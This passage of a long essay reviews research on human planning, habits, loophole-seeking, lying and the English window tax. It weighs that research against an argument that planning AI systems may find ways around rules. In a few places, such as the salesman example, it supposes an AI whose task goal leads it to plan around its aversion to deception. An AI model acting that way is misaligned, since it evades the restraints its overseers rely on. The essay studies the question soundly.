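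People became less consistent as the puzzles demanded more planning. On harder puzzles, the program matched them better if it made more of its moves at random. People also preferred points with many onward connections, even when these were not on the shortest path. Such points help a player who can't foresee the whole route, because they leave more ways to continue if the first plan fails.

The results may overstate how deeply people usually plan. The researchers analysed only the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 puzzles, who were probably the keenest players. The task may also have favoured planning, since players could see the whole map, nothing on it changed, and quick solutions earned more points. Eluchans and colleagues don't claim that people search the way their programs do. A player might instead see the shape of a good path at a glance, or start with a short plan and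 extend it until it seems good enough.

Looking ahead eight gems is also easier than looking ahead eight moves in chess, because the gems stay where they are and no opponent replies. According to studies that Eluchans and colleagues review, top chess players look ahead about four to five moves on average and seven to nine at most, though another study put the average for grandmasters at nearly 14.

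People plan further ahead as they gain experience, up to a point. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues showed this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), using a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. They fitted a search model to players' moves to estimate planning depth and found that stronger players searched further ahead. Some psychologists think experts can search deeper partly because they recognise familiar patterns of pieces, which would make even deep planning depend on what a player has already learned.

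### Deciding when to think

If Kool and colleagues are right, people save planning for decisions where it is worth the effort. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues tested this in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025), using over 12 million online games. For each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to find the move that looked best after a very shallow search and the one that looked best after a deep search. They measured the benefit of thinking as the increase in the player's chance of winning from playing the second move instead of the first.

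Players spent longer on positions where thinking would help more. In games with one minute per player, they spent about 0.7 seconds more on a move when thinking would raise their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it would make no difference. In games with ten minutes per player, the difference was nearly seven seconds. The pattern was somewhat stronger in better players.

Players can't know in advance how useful thinking will be, so Russek and colleagues also estimated how useful it would have seemed beforehand. This estimate explained thinking times better than the actual usefulness did. Players spent longer on positions where several moves looked about equally good, even when the obvious move turned out to be right.

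These results suggest that shallow planning can be a choice. The people who looked one move ahead in Collins's games played each game only once, and may have been able to look further if more had depended on it. But the time a player spends on a move shows only that she is thinking, not how far ahead she looks.

### From games to goals in life

Experiments like these show that people can plan beyond what they have learned, which is enough to reject the idea that they merely replay old responses. They also show that people usually look only a short way ahead. But the claim that planning is a social habit was about long-term decisions, such as choosing a career, and a game that lasts a few minutes can't settle it.

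Games also make planning easier, because the experimenter tells the player her goal and the rules define her possible moves. The commuter has to realise for herself that her sister's bicycle could help her get home, and the board games and gem puzzles don't measure this ability. People may depend on experience most here, since habits can affect which goals and options they consider.

Planning is also easier in everyday life than in a game for other reasons. The commuter can take the ferry and work out the rest on the far side, so she can make a long trip with a series of short plans. Each step can also include many actions, as "take the ferry" includes dozens she already knows how to perform. Planning in stages fails when an early step rules out later ones, as in the gem puzzles with dead ends. If the last ferry back leaves before she learns that her sister is away, she will be stranded.

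None of these experiments could have shown people planning a way round a rule, because the games didn't allow illegal moves. But some ways round a rule require very little planning. The commuter needs to look only one step ahead to see that the gap in the barrier would let her onto the bridge. She would need a much longer plan to buy a work vest, learn when the guards change and prepare a story in case one questions her, and she would have to make the parts fit together before she set out.

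## What habits contribute to plans

Planning requires a goal and some routes to compare. Before the commuter can plan a way past the guard, she has to want to cross the bridge and think of the work vest. Nobody has time to consider every possibility, which Kool and colleagues illustrate by imagining someone who considers goals in alphabetical order, starting with running off with an aardvark.

Some psychologists think that habits solve this problem. If they are right, even a plan that goes beyond any existing habit may depend on habits for its aim, its components or its predicted outcome. This matters to both sides of the argument about AI, because Carlsmith describes human planning as something people can apply to any task, while shard theorists hold that learned values direct it.

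### Choosing a goal from habit

Kool and colleagues explain how a person could select a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. Their example is a journalist, who pursues much the same goals every day, such as finding out what has happened and getting interviews. Getting interviews stays worthwhile from day to day, so she can adopt that goal without thinking. But reaching a president takes quite different steps from reaching a dissident, so she has to plan those steps afresh.

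In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, Cushman and Morris (2015) tested the idea with modified versions of the two-step task. In one version, each round offers a player two of four actions. Actions 1 and 3 usually lead to a blue screen, and actions 2 and 4 usually lead to a red one. Each action also has the same small chance of leading to a green screen instead. Suppose the player picks action 1, which suggests she was aiming for blue, but lands on green and wins money there. The next round offers her actions 3 and 4.

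- If she only plans, the win gives her no reason to prefer either action, because both are equally likely to lead to green.
- If she only stores values for actions, the win has raised the value of action 1, which is no use to her now.
- If she stores values for goals, the win has raised the value of aiming for blue. She then uses her knowledge of the task to work out that action 3 leads to blue, and picks it.

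People showed this third pattern in several experiments. After winning by accident on a screen they were not aiming for, they became more likely to pursue the same goal by a different action. In *Habits of thought*, Morris (2022) concludes that people persist in goals that have brought them rewards even when they know the rewards are irrelevant.

It is less clear that such goals are habits in the strict sense. In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (Ballard, Waskom and colleagues, 2024), 86 people judged a field of moving shapes by colour, shape or direction, depending on a cue. A correct answer had an 85% chance of earning a reward under one rule and a 15% chance under the other two. The researchers then announced that there would be no more rewards. People remained slightly more accurate and about 1.7% faster at the rule that had been rewarded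 most often. They were not reliably worse at using the other rules when cued to, so the lasting effect of the reward did not make them inflexible. Because the cue specified the rule, the experiment measured how well people carried out a goal, not which goal they would have chosen.

Habitual goals are a problem for anyone who hopes that heuristics will restrain planning. Consider a salesman who has earned a bonus for years by closing deals before the end of the month. On the 28th he wakes up wanting to close a deal and doesn't ask whether it is worth closing. He then plans with all his ingenuity, and may find a new way around the company's limit on discounts. His habit supplied the goal but didn't limit how he could reach it. Soares's imaginary AI, which has the goal of finishing its task but only an aversion to deceptive thoughts, is in a similar position.

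Habit could just as well supply a decent goal, since it favours whichever goals have been rewarded before. A salesman whose customers have thanked him for years for his frank advice may start each conversation wanting to give it, and plan just as cleverly to do so.

### Which options come to mind

Someone with a goal still has to think of ways to reach it. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that people first think of options that have generally served them well, then use planning to choose among those few.

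In one simulation, an agent had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Recalling an action's stored value took no time, evaluating the action for the present situation took 1 unit, and carrying it out took 25. An agent that evaluated every action spent 1,000 units doing so and had time to act only once. An agent that evaluated nothing could act 41 times, but often chose badly. An agent that evaluated the five actions with the best stored values before each choice could act 34 times and usually did better. When stored values were an imperfect guide to the present situation, the agent earned the most by evaluating between 2 and 12 actions.

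To find out whether people do this, the researchers asked them to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. People had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had rejected at once, and rated each one. The 185 people in the analysis generally liked most of the foods they had thought of, but many of those foods were unsuitable for the occasion:

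| | Better than average | Worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| How much people generally liked the foods they thought of | 66% | 13% |
| How well the foods they thought of suited the restrictions | 49% | 33% |
| How well the foods they chose suited the restrictions | 85% | 3% |

General liking had a strong influence on which foods came to mind and no detectable influence on which of them people chose.

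People may misremember what they considered, and their favourite foods differ from other foods in many ways. In further experiments, the researchers therefore created the stored values themselves. Over 132 choices between pairs of months, people learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, for which May is the best answer. Months with more points came to mind more often, even though people knew that the points no longer mattered. The effect was small. In the first of these experiments, the odds that someone thought of a month were about 40% higher if it had been worth 12 points rather than 1.

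Habitually good options may come to mind even when they are the worst possible answers. In another experiment, Morris and colleagues asked people to imagine that someone had offered to cook for them, and to name the meal they would least want. Favourite meals still came to mind, even though the task ruled them out, according to a summary of an earlier version of the work (Morris, Phillips and Cushman, 2016, *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice*). This is weaker evidence than the experiment with months, because people may know more meals they like than dislike.

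Marta's aversion to stealing could work partly in this way. If taking money from a till has never done her any good, it will seldom occur to her as a way to pay the rent. But the experiments give better evidence that rewards bring options to mind than that punishment keeps them out. People were slightly more likely to think of the very worst months than of mediocre ones. In a version with 1,787 people, half learned how many points they would lose for each month, and the stored values made no detectable difference for this half. Years of scolding might therefore make Marta more likely to notice the till.

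This kind of protection also ends as soon as someone else suggests the option. If a friend asks Marta why she doesn't just borrow from the till, her aversion can still count against the idea when she judges it. But someone who had behaved well only because the idea never occurred to her would have nothing to stop her. The same mechanism makes a way around a rule easier to think of the second time. A driver who once got through a closed road by claiming to live there will probably think of that excuse at the next barrier, even if he has told himself never to use it again.

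### Cutting off a branch

Habit or reflex may also stop people from thinking an option through. Quentin Huys and colleagues proposed in 2012 that when people imagine a series of choices and come to a large loss, they stop considering that series, even if it is the best one. Suppose one investment costs £50 now and returns £120 later, while another costs £5 and returns £20. The first makes a profit of £70 and the second £15. Someone who stops considering the first investment at the £50 loss doesn't get as far as the £120 return, so she chooses the second.

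When Marta pictures the open drawer, she might reflexively stop the thought before she imagines the rent being paid. This reflex would protect her differently from an aversion, which a desperate enough need for money can outweigh, because it would keep her from imagining the benefit that she would otherwise weigh.

The reflex responds to how painful an option is to imagine, and painful options are not always wrong. Marta would also hate to imagine telling the landlord that she can't pay. If she recoils from that conversation more than from stealing from the drawer, the reflex removes the honest option and leaves the theft. Someone who hides a small mistake at work, and then has to cover that up too, may have started because they couldn't think past the moment of owning up.

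### A few steps ahead, then a stored value

When people stop planning before the end of a path, they need some estimate of what lies beyond. A stored value can provide it. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this strategy "plan-until-habit". For a plan that looks two steps ahead:

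value of plan = reward of step 1 + γ × reward of step 2 + γ² × stored value of where step 2 leads

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The commuter only cares about getting home quickly, so γ can be 1 and each minute can count as −1:

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Stored value of the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | walk to the pier, −10 | cross the river, −15 | −20 | −45 |
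| Tunnel | drive to the tunnel, −15 | queue and drive through, −25 | −10 | −50 |

She takes the ferry. But her stored value for the far pier dates from last year, when a bus met every boat. The company has since cancelled the bus, and the rest of the journey now takes 40 minutes on foot. She has read about this, so if she had imagined one more step, she would have valued the ferry at −65 and driven through the tunnel. Her plan was new and her reasoning was sound, but she ended the plan with an old, habitual estimate of the pier's value.

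Keramati and colleagues looked for this strategy with a longer version of the two-step task. Players made two choices in a row and finished at one of four places, only one of which held a reward. The reward stayed there for about five rounds and then moved. As in the original task, each choice usually led to one destination and occasionally to another. After a win, the three strategies recommend different first choices in the next round:

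| What happened in the winning round | Plan both steps | Plan one step, then use stored values | Use stored values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both destinations usual | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| Only the second unusual | switch | repeat | repeat |
| Only the first unusual | switch | switch | repeat |
| Both unusual | repeat | switch | repeat |

The difference is clearest in the last row. When both destinations are unusual, the two surprises cancel out, and the reward is in a place that the player's original first choice usually leads towards. A player who plans both steps sees this and repeats the choice, while one who plans only one step remembers that the middle screen led to a win and switches to the choice that usually leads to that screen.

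Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and plan-until-habit explained people's first choices best, and adding pure habit did not improve it. The group with 0.7 seconds planned less deeply and relied more on stored values. At the second choice, where only one step remained, habit had a weight of 0.59 in that group and 0.37 in the group with two seconds. The groups were small, but the same individuals tended to rely on stored values at both choices, which is expected if some people generally plan less far ahead.

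The results also rule out a simpler version of pruning, in which people cut off a branch and put nothing in its place. The first choice never earned a reward directly, so a player who ignored everything after the first step would have valued both options at zero and chosen at random.

Habitual goals can't explain them either. A player who had come to value the place she aimed for would aim for it again after any win, so she would repeat her first choice in every row of the table. People may combine habit and planning differently in different situations, and Kool and colleagues consider it unclear whether these combinations operate together or one at a time.

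If learned values enter a plan where the planning stops, their influence should shrink as a person looks further ahead, which gives some support to Ruthenis's prediction that control passes from heuristics to search. But this depends on what the learned value represents. Suppose the commuter imagines putting on the work vest and walking up to the guard, then stops planning and relies on a stored value of −60 for lying to people in uniform, learned when a policeman caught her doing it. If she imagines one step more, she may realise that this guard never asks questions, and the −60 disappears from the sum. But if she objects to deceiving him whether or not he notices, the −60 is a cost of the deception itself and stays in the sum however far ahead she looks.

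Better planning removes a person's restraint if they hold back only because they expect trouble, but not if they care about the act itself. The two kinds of restraint can produce identical behaviour in someone who looks only two steps ahead.

### Habits as building blocks

Habits can also be ready-made parts of a plan. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, treat a habit as a sequence of actions that a person selects as a unit when it suits her goal. Someone who decides to tie her shoelaces doesn't decide on each loop. On this view, a person always selects habits by planning, but she doesn't check the steps inside a sequence while it is running.

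The view offers a different explanation of the apparently model-free choices in the original two-step task. Suppose a player decides on "left, then left" before the round begins and ignores the colour of the screen in between. If she wins, she sees a picture of money, which looks the same whichever screen she passed through. She learns that "left, then left" leads to money and plans to repeat it, even after a rare transition, so her planned choices look model-free.

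*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) changed the task to separate the two explanations, model-free reinforcement learning (RL) and planning with action sequences. Players could now receive anything from −5 to 5 points, instead of just winning or not winning. In simulations of this version, a planner who used sequences no longer looked model-free. Real players showed signs of both choosing some sequences as units and repeating single actions because those actions had been rewarded. Morris's later work found that people chose the sequences by planning alone, so habit does not seem to affect every level of a decision.

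Oh and Collins, in *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, show how a practised response can take over partway through a task. Students learned which keys moved a figure through a maze, then learned a second version with two of the keys swapped. A colour at the start of each round indicated the version, but it disappeared before the last step, so students had to remember it. Those who had practised the first version 600 times were more likely to revert to its keys than those who had practised it 200 times, mainly when they responded within the first second. The difference had largely disappeared by the end of the three seconds allowed. Oh and Collins had to exclude about half of the participants, many for careless or strategic key-pressing, so the result needs to be replicated.

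Of the ways habits contribute to plans, combining routines fits the argument from human planning best. A commuter who takes the ferry and borrows a bicycle combines routines, and so does someone who gets past a guard by dressing for work, walking briskly and nodding to the man at the gate. Each routine is harmless and familiar, like the separate skills of Soares's AI, so the person getting past the guard may feel no aversion to any of them.

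Routines can also bring a safeguard into a plan even when it works against the person's goal. A bookkeeper who means to hide a payment may still email the auditor a copy of the accounts because that is part of her month-end routine. The safeguard works only if she plans in whole routines, because if she goes through the steps one by one, she will notice the email and leave it out.

### Habits without values

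In most of these accounts, habits store something about reward. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in 2019 that a habit instead grows stronger whenever someone repeats an action in the same situation, whether or not it does them any good. For the commuter who drives to the closed bridge five evenings in a row, each wasted trip would weaken the habit if it is a stored value but strengthen it if it comes from repetition alone. In the second case, only planning or a change of route could break the habit.

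Morris and colleagues tested whether repetition or value better explains what comes to mind. In a version of the dental experiment with 105 people, whether a food came to mind was predicted almost three times as strongly by how much the person liked it as by how often they ate it. In one of the experiments with months, the researchers had people choose some months more often than others of equal value, and this had no detectable effect on which months came to mind later. Value therefore seems to matter more than repetition in generating options. Habits of movement, such as turning at the usual lights, may work differently. Wood and colleagues' description of habit as a direct link from situation to response fits them better, and Morris and Cushman accept that model-free learning may describe some other kind of unplanned behaviour.

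The difference affects how easily one lapse leads to another. Suppose Marta borrows £10 from the till one evening, puts it back the next day, and nobody notices. If repetition is what matters, one lapse barely weakens a habit built over hundreds of honest evenings. But if value matters instead, borrowing from the till is more likely to come to mind the next time she is short of money, because it solved her problem before.

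## Whether deliberation leads people to break rules

The third step of the argument from human planning is that reasoning can lead people to find ways around rules. For example, Marta could take £10 from the café's till on impulse, or she could spend an hour with the accounts working out how to hide a larger theft. The hour of planning sounds more dangerous, but it also gives her time to think about the owner and about how she would feel the next morning.

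To study whether deliberation leads people to break rules, psychologists usually have them play games for money. They hurry, tire or distract some players and let the others take their time. The selfish choice in these games is easy to see, so thinking mainly affects whether people make it. Studies of loopholes and taxes are better evidence of whether thinking helps people find a way around a rule.

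### Giving in a hurry

Researchers often measure cooperation with the public goods game. Suppose four strangers each receive £10 and privately decide how much of it to put into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four, including anyone who gave nothing:

payoff = 10 − own contribution + (2 × total contributions) ÷ 4

| | Each player who gives £10 ends with | Each player who gives nothing ends with |
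|---|---|---|
| All four give | £20 | – |
| Three give | £15 | £25 |
| One gives | £5 | £15 |
| Nobody gives | – | £10 |

Each pound a player gives returns only 50p to her, so she always earns more by keeping it. But the group earns the most when everyone gives everything.

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) ran ten studies with economic games and found that people who decided faster cooperated more. In one study, people also gave more when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, the theory behind this work, people learn in everyday life that cooperating benefits them, because they meet the same people again and have a reputation to keep. They bring this rule of thumb to the experiment, but if they have time to think, some realise that nobody can reward or punish them later, and they keep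 their money.

In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the time-pressure experiment, using a protocol that Rand had vetted. The result depended on whom they counted:

| Extra giving under time pressure | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 percentage points | −0.4 percentage points |
| Only people who kept to the time limits | 15.3 percentage points | 10.4 percentage points |

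Comparing everyone, including those who broke the time limits, is fairer. About 66% of the people who had to hurry missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of those who had to wait answered too early. Counting only those who kept to the limits compares the fastest third of one group with nearly all of the other.

Suppose, for example, that a third of people are naturally quick and give 80% of their money, that the rest are slow and give 50%, and that hurrying changes nobody's decision. Only the quick people meet the deadline, so the hurried group seems to give 80%. The group that waits includes both kinds of people and gives 60% on average. Time pressure would falsely appear to raise giving by 20 percentage points.

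Only a third of the people met the deadline, so the replication was a weak test of haste. But if haste had raised giving by 15 points among that third, the average for the whole group would have risen by about 5 points, and it didn't rise at all. Rand's meta-analysis, published the year before, had found that intuition favours cooperation. The large replication is better evidence because the laboratories settled their method and analysis in advance.

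Even if the theory is right, we can learn little from it about whether deliberation leads people to break rules, because a player who keeps her £10 may disappoint the others but doesn't break the game's rules.

### Lying in a hurry

Experiments on lying address the question more directly, because the players know they are supposed to tell the truth. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) gives the example of a customer who pays for a cappuccino with a $5 note and gets change for a $20 note. There is a queue behind her, so she has to decide at once whether to point out the mistake.

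Deliberation could make people either more or less likely to lie for money. The truth comes to mind first, and people respond more slowly when told to lie. But turning down money takes self-control, which may fail when people are tired or rushed. Köbis and colleagues combined 73 experiments, with 12,711 participants, in which researchers had pushed some people to rely on intuition. Fourteen of the experiments used time pressure, and another 30 wore people out beforehand, for instance with a demanding task or a lack of sleep. The rest gave people numbers to memorise, prompted them to trust their intuition, or tested them in their native language on the theory that people think more carefully in a foreign one.

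The results depended on who would pay for the lie. In 57 of the experiments the victim was abstract, such as the research budget, and in 16 it was concrete, such as another participant. Köbis and colleagues also looked separately at the seven most precise experiments, which included a third of all the participants:

| Victim | Effect of intuition on the odds of lying, all experiments | Most precise experiments |
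|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 46% higher | 57% higher |
| Concrete | no clear difference | 34% lower |

The odds of lying are the number of liars divided by the number of honest people. If 40% of people lie when they have time to think, 46% higher odds mean that 49% lie when they rely on intuition. Valerio Capraro ran the largest experiment with a concrete victim, in which 43% of people lied under time pressure and 56% lied without it.

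Köbis and colleagues suggest that a temptation like this quickly makes people want both to take the money and to avoid hurting anyone. These two reactions may cancel out when a particular person would lose. If Marta worked for a large chain, she might be more likely to steal if she decided in a hurry than if she had time to think. In a small café, she would immediately be reluctant to hurt the owner, and she might need time to find an excuse for stealing.

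There is a simpler explanation for the results with concrete victims. In many of those experiments, one player sends a message and another decides whether to act on it. A liar has to predict whether the other player will believe her, so people in a hurry may tell the truth because they haven't worked out how to profit from a lie. Pitesa and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only who would lose from a lie. They still found that intuition made people more honest towards another participant and less honest towards the research budget, but they had fewer than 30 people in each group.

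All of these averages need some caution because results varied widely between experiments, and all four of the most precise experiments with concrete victims came from Capraro and his colleagues. Psychologists also dispute whether a demanding task uses up self-control. In recent years, failed replications, allegations of fraud and retractions have damaged confidence in research on dishonesty generally.

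When lying would hurt only abstract victims, rather than anyone in particular, people who had time to think lied less. This result still counts against the view that honesty is a reflex that reasoning weakens. Most of the rules that institutions depend on, such as paying taxes and fares, protect abstract victims.

### Acting against one's usual conduct

An average can also hide people who respond in opposite ways. Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020), in *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters*, asked 40 people in a brain scanner to find three differences between the two pictures in each pair. Participants earned money by reporting that they had found all three, and never had to point them out. Some pairs had only one or two differences, so anyone who reported finding three in those pairs was lying. The researchers told participants that the study was about visual search and marketing,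 and none guessed its real purpose.

On average, people cheated on 26% of their opportunities, but some cheated only once or twice and others passed up only one or two chances. The size of the reward had no detectable effect. People cheated more when the lie was smaller, on 36% of the pairs with two differences and 16% of the pairs with one.

Speer and colleagues were mainly interested in brain regions associated with cognitive control, which is the ability to override a first response. People who cheated often had more activity in two of these regions when they were honest than when they cheated. For one of the regions, the left inferior frontal gyrus, the researchers' statistical model relates activity to cheating roughly as follows:

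change in the log-odds of cheating per unit of activity = 0.42 − 0.38 × c

Here c is how much more the person cheated than average, in standard deviations. For different people, this gives:

| How often the person cheated | Odds of cheating after a one-unit rise in activity |
|---|---|
| Almost never | 2.2 times as high |
| 26% of opportunities (average) | 1.5 times as high |
| 52% of opportunities | about the same |
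| 78% of opportunities | 0.7 times as high |

Speer and colleagues conclude that cognitive control helps people go against their "moral default", which a habitual cheat must do to be honest and an honest person must do to cheat. If so, cognitive control helps people override whatever they usually do, whether or not it is moral. The commuter needs the same ability to drive past the turn for the closed bridge.

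The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers measured control but did not change it, and activity in a brain region doesn't show what someone is thinking. They also used the same choices to decide who was honest and to study how those people cheated. An honest person who cheated only once or twice provides little information about what happens in the brain when honest people cheat. But the idea would explain why experiments that hurry or tire people give mixed results, since each includes a different proportion of honest people and cheats.

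### Doing what the words allow

In all these games, cheating only requires a false claim. Everyday rules often leave room for cleverer ways around them. *Loopholes: A window into value alignment and the communication of meaning* describes a child who was told it was time to put the tablet down. The child put it down on the table and kept watching the film.

Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, surveyed 260 parents about 425 children and found that loophole behaviour is common and takes many forms. In a workshop paper on the research, Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues (2021) report that it begins at around age five or six.

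Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman propose that people use loopholes when their goals conflict with someone else's but they are under pressure to cooperate. Suppose the child values the rest of the film at 3, the trouble from refusing openly at −5, and the trouble from using a loophole at −1. Obeying is then worth 0, refusing is worth 3 − 5 = −2, and using the loophole is worth 3 − 1 = 2. If refusing brought no trouble, the child would have no reason to use the loophole.

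Adults and children both seem to expect less trouble for using a loophole than for refusing outright, according to earlier findings cited in *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023). Parece and colleagues add that a loophole seems worse when it also involves a moral violation. For example, people may disapprove of someone who promises not to "take" money from the till and then gets a friend to take it for her.

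A child who uses a loophole has to know what the adult wants, notice that the words allow something else, and predict how the adult will react. This is the way of getting around rules described in the third step, and it requires very little planning. Using a loophole differs from honest misunderstanding, because a child who misunderstood would stop once the adult explained.

The survey doesn't show how often children work out a loophole for themselves. They can learn one from an older sibling or repeat one that worked before. Parents may also mistake confusion for cunning, and they are more likely to remember the clever cases.

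### A tax on windows

Adults look for loopholes in laws, where more money is at stake. One of the best-documented cases involves England's window tax, which lasted from 1696 to 1851. The government wanted to tax wealth, and large houses usually had many windows. Inspectors could count windows from the street, whereas an earlier tax on fireplaces had required them to go inside.

*The Window Tax* (Oates and Schwab, 2015) used local tax records to find out how people responded to a tax on windows. Between 1747 and 1757, houses with up to nine windows were exempt. The tax was 6 pence per window for houses with 10 to 14 windows, 9 pence for 15 to 19, and 1 shilling (12 pence) for 20 or more. Each rate applied to every window in the house, so the tenth window cost 5 shillings a year. That was more than 1% of an average income, which was a little under £20 (400 shillings) a year.

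If people had ignored the tax, the share of houses should have changed gradually from one number of windows to the next. Oates and Schwab instead found sharp peaks just below each threshold in a sample of 496 homes, most of them in the market town of Ludlow:

| Windows | Yearly window tax | Share of houses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 4.2% |
| **9** | none | **18.8%** |
| 10 | 5 shillings | 4.2% |
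| 13 | 6 shillings 6 pence | 6.0% |
| **14** | 7 shillings | **17.7%** |
| 15 | 11 shillings 3 pence | 1.6% |
| 18 | 13 shillings 6 pence | 3.4% |
| **19** | 14 shillings 3 pence | **6.5%** |
| 20 | £1 | 1.0% |

In 1761 Parliament extended the window tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a sample of 170 houses from the next few years, 27.4% had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The later houses were in Wiltshire and Hampshire, so some of the difference could be regional. But houses with six or eight windows were rare there, and a regional preference for small houses would not explain that.

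Before 1747, people often covered their windows until the tax collector had left. Others put a few sacks of grain in a living room to pass it off as a storeroom, or bribed the assessor. Parliament then introduced a fine of 20 shillings for each window that someone blocked up and reopened without telling the tax surveyor. Oates and Schwab think this greatly reduced evasion, so most of the peaks after 1747 probably reflect real changes to houses. These changes were legal, but they defeated the purpose of the tax because they let rich families pay less without being any less rich.

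### Calculating or copying

Peaks in tax records don't show that each householder worked out what to do. In 1848 the president of the Carpenters' Society in London told Parliament that people in nearly every house on Compton Street in Soho had hired him to reduce the number of windows. Some of those families may have done the calculation themselves, but others may have followed their neighbours or taken the carpenter's advice.

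The exact positions of the peaks help to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a man with ten windows bricks one up and saves 5 shillings a year in tax. If his neighbour has 13 windows and copies him by bricking up one, she saves only sixpence. To pay nothing, she has to brick up four, which saves her 6 shillings and 6 pence a year and is worth doing only if she values those four windows at less than that. If people had copied each other blindly, houses would have been spread across many numbers of windows, but the peaks were at 9, 14 and 19. Someone must have applied the thresholds to each house, although it could have been the carpenter rather than the owner.

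The peaks also moved when the law changed. A habit of building houses with nine windows could not have produced a peak at seven within a few years of the new thresholds. People had to learn the new rule and work out what it meant for their own houses, or hear from someone who had. After that, copying could explain much of the shift, because a builder who knew that houses with seven windows sold well would not have to know why.

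Sometimes one person reasoned about how to reduce the window tax and others lived with the result. In large city tenements, the landlord paid the tax on the whole building, so two flats with six windows each counted as twelve windows (Oates and Schwab, 2014). Landlords therefore blocked up windows and left their tenants without light or fresh air. In 1781 a doctor in Carlisle traced an outbreak of typhus that killed 52 people to a house where six poor families lived with nearly every window bricked up. His diagnosis may have been wrong, but later medical officers also considered the tax a danger to health.

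Many households did not move to a threshold, even with so much to gain. In a simulation that Oates and Schwab built to match the Ludlow records, about 30% of households chose 9 or 14 windows because of the tax. The others already had few enough windows or wanted the light enough to pay the tax.

### Employees who stay where they are

Modern income taxes also have thresholds, but most wage earners do little to adjust their incomes to them. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) searched American tax returns for clusters of people at incomes where the tax rate changes. He found a clear cluster of self-employed people, but not wage earners, at the first threshold of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the earnings of low-paid workers. He also found a cluster at the point where people begin to owe income tax, but none at any other threshold.

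People have less incentive to stay below an income-tax threshold than they had to stay below the window-tax threshold. A tenth window made the other nine taxable, whereas someone who crosses an income-tax threshold pays the higher rate only on what she earns above it. If the rate rises from 15% to 25%, she keeps $75 of the next $100 she earns instead of $85, so she may reasonably decide to ignore the threshold.

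Whether people break a rule also depends on whether they have the opportunity. A self-employed plumber can decide which jobs to report, and Saez shows that a simple model of tax evasion can account for the cluster at the tax credit. An employer usually reports an employee's wages, so the employee would have to change her hours or her job to change her reported income. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2010), who studied about 2.4 million Danish wage earners a year, propose that for most people the tax saved isn't worth the effort of looking for a different job. They therefore expect people to respond more to larger changes in the tax rate.

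Chetty and colleagues also expect firms to offer more jobs at incomes that many workers prefer. An employee could then earn an income exactly at a threshold without ever having thought about tax. As with the carpenter in Soho, one person's calculation would influence the behavior of many others.

Lack of information is another obstacle. Most Americans who qualify for the tax credit know that it exists, but far fewer understand how the amount depends on their income. When self-employed people move to an area where many others report the income that brings the largest refund, they become more likely to report it too, probably because they learn about it from neighbours or tax preparers. Wage earners can also respond to a threshold when it is important enough to them. For example, some older Americans keep their earnings at the level above which the government starts to reduce their pension.

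The wage earners' behaviour shows that people who could find a way round a rule often don't look for one, because they would gain little from it or couldn't use it. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how well people can reason.

### When the stakes rise

Wu, Ren and colleagues, in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, suggest that people usually follow simple moral rules to save effort, but reason more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. Kool and colleagues propose the same trade-off for planning in general.

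They tested it on 200 people with two stories. In one, a doctor has ten patients waiting, and the first in line is not the most seriously ill. The patients' symptoms range from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version and from medium to high in the other. In the second story, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue without asking them. He offers either $50,000 or $5 million. People rated how acceptable it would be to follow or break the usual rule, from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable):

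| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient in line | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Paint the doors | 4.4 | 5.3 |

The researchers also asked how much Hank should give his neighbours if he accepted. With $5 million on offer, many people suggested sharing half of it among them. This suggests that they had imagined what the neighbours would agree to, rather than only what it would cost to repaint a door. (The same dilemmas gave mixed results with three language models of the time.)

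Higher stakes could have changed people's answers without making them think harder. Someone who applies the rule "wait your turn unless you are in danger" would answer the two medical stories differently with equally little thought. Wu and colleagues did not measure or limit thinking time, and they note that earlier experiments with time pressure gave conflicting results on whether haste makes people follow moral rules more closely. People were also judging what would be acceptable for someone else, which is easier than doing it themselves.

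The medical story shows that people can have good reasons to break a rule. A queue is a fair way to share a doctor's time when everyone can wait, but if a patient further back is in danger, someone who knows what the queue is for will let her go first. The landlord who bricked up his tenants' windows also understood what the rule was for, but he cared only about what it cost him.

### Who finds the way round

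These findings don't support the idea that reasoning generally makes people less obedient. Reflection seems to make people more honest when the victim is abstract, may make them less honest when a particular person would lose, and has no reliable effect on whether they share money with strangers. But the third step requires only that people who want to get round a rule can sometimes work out how, and the window tax is good evidence that they can.

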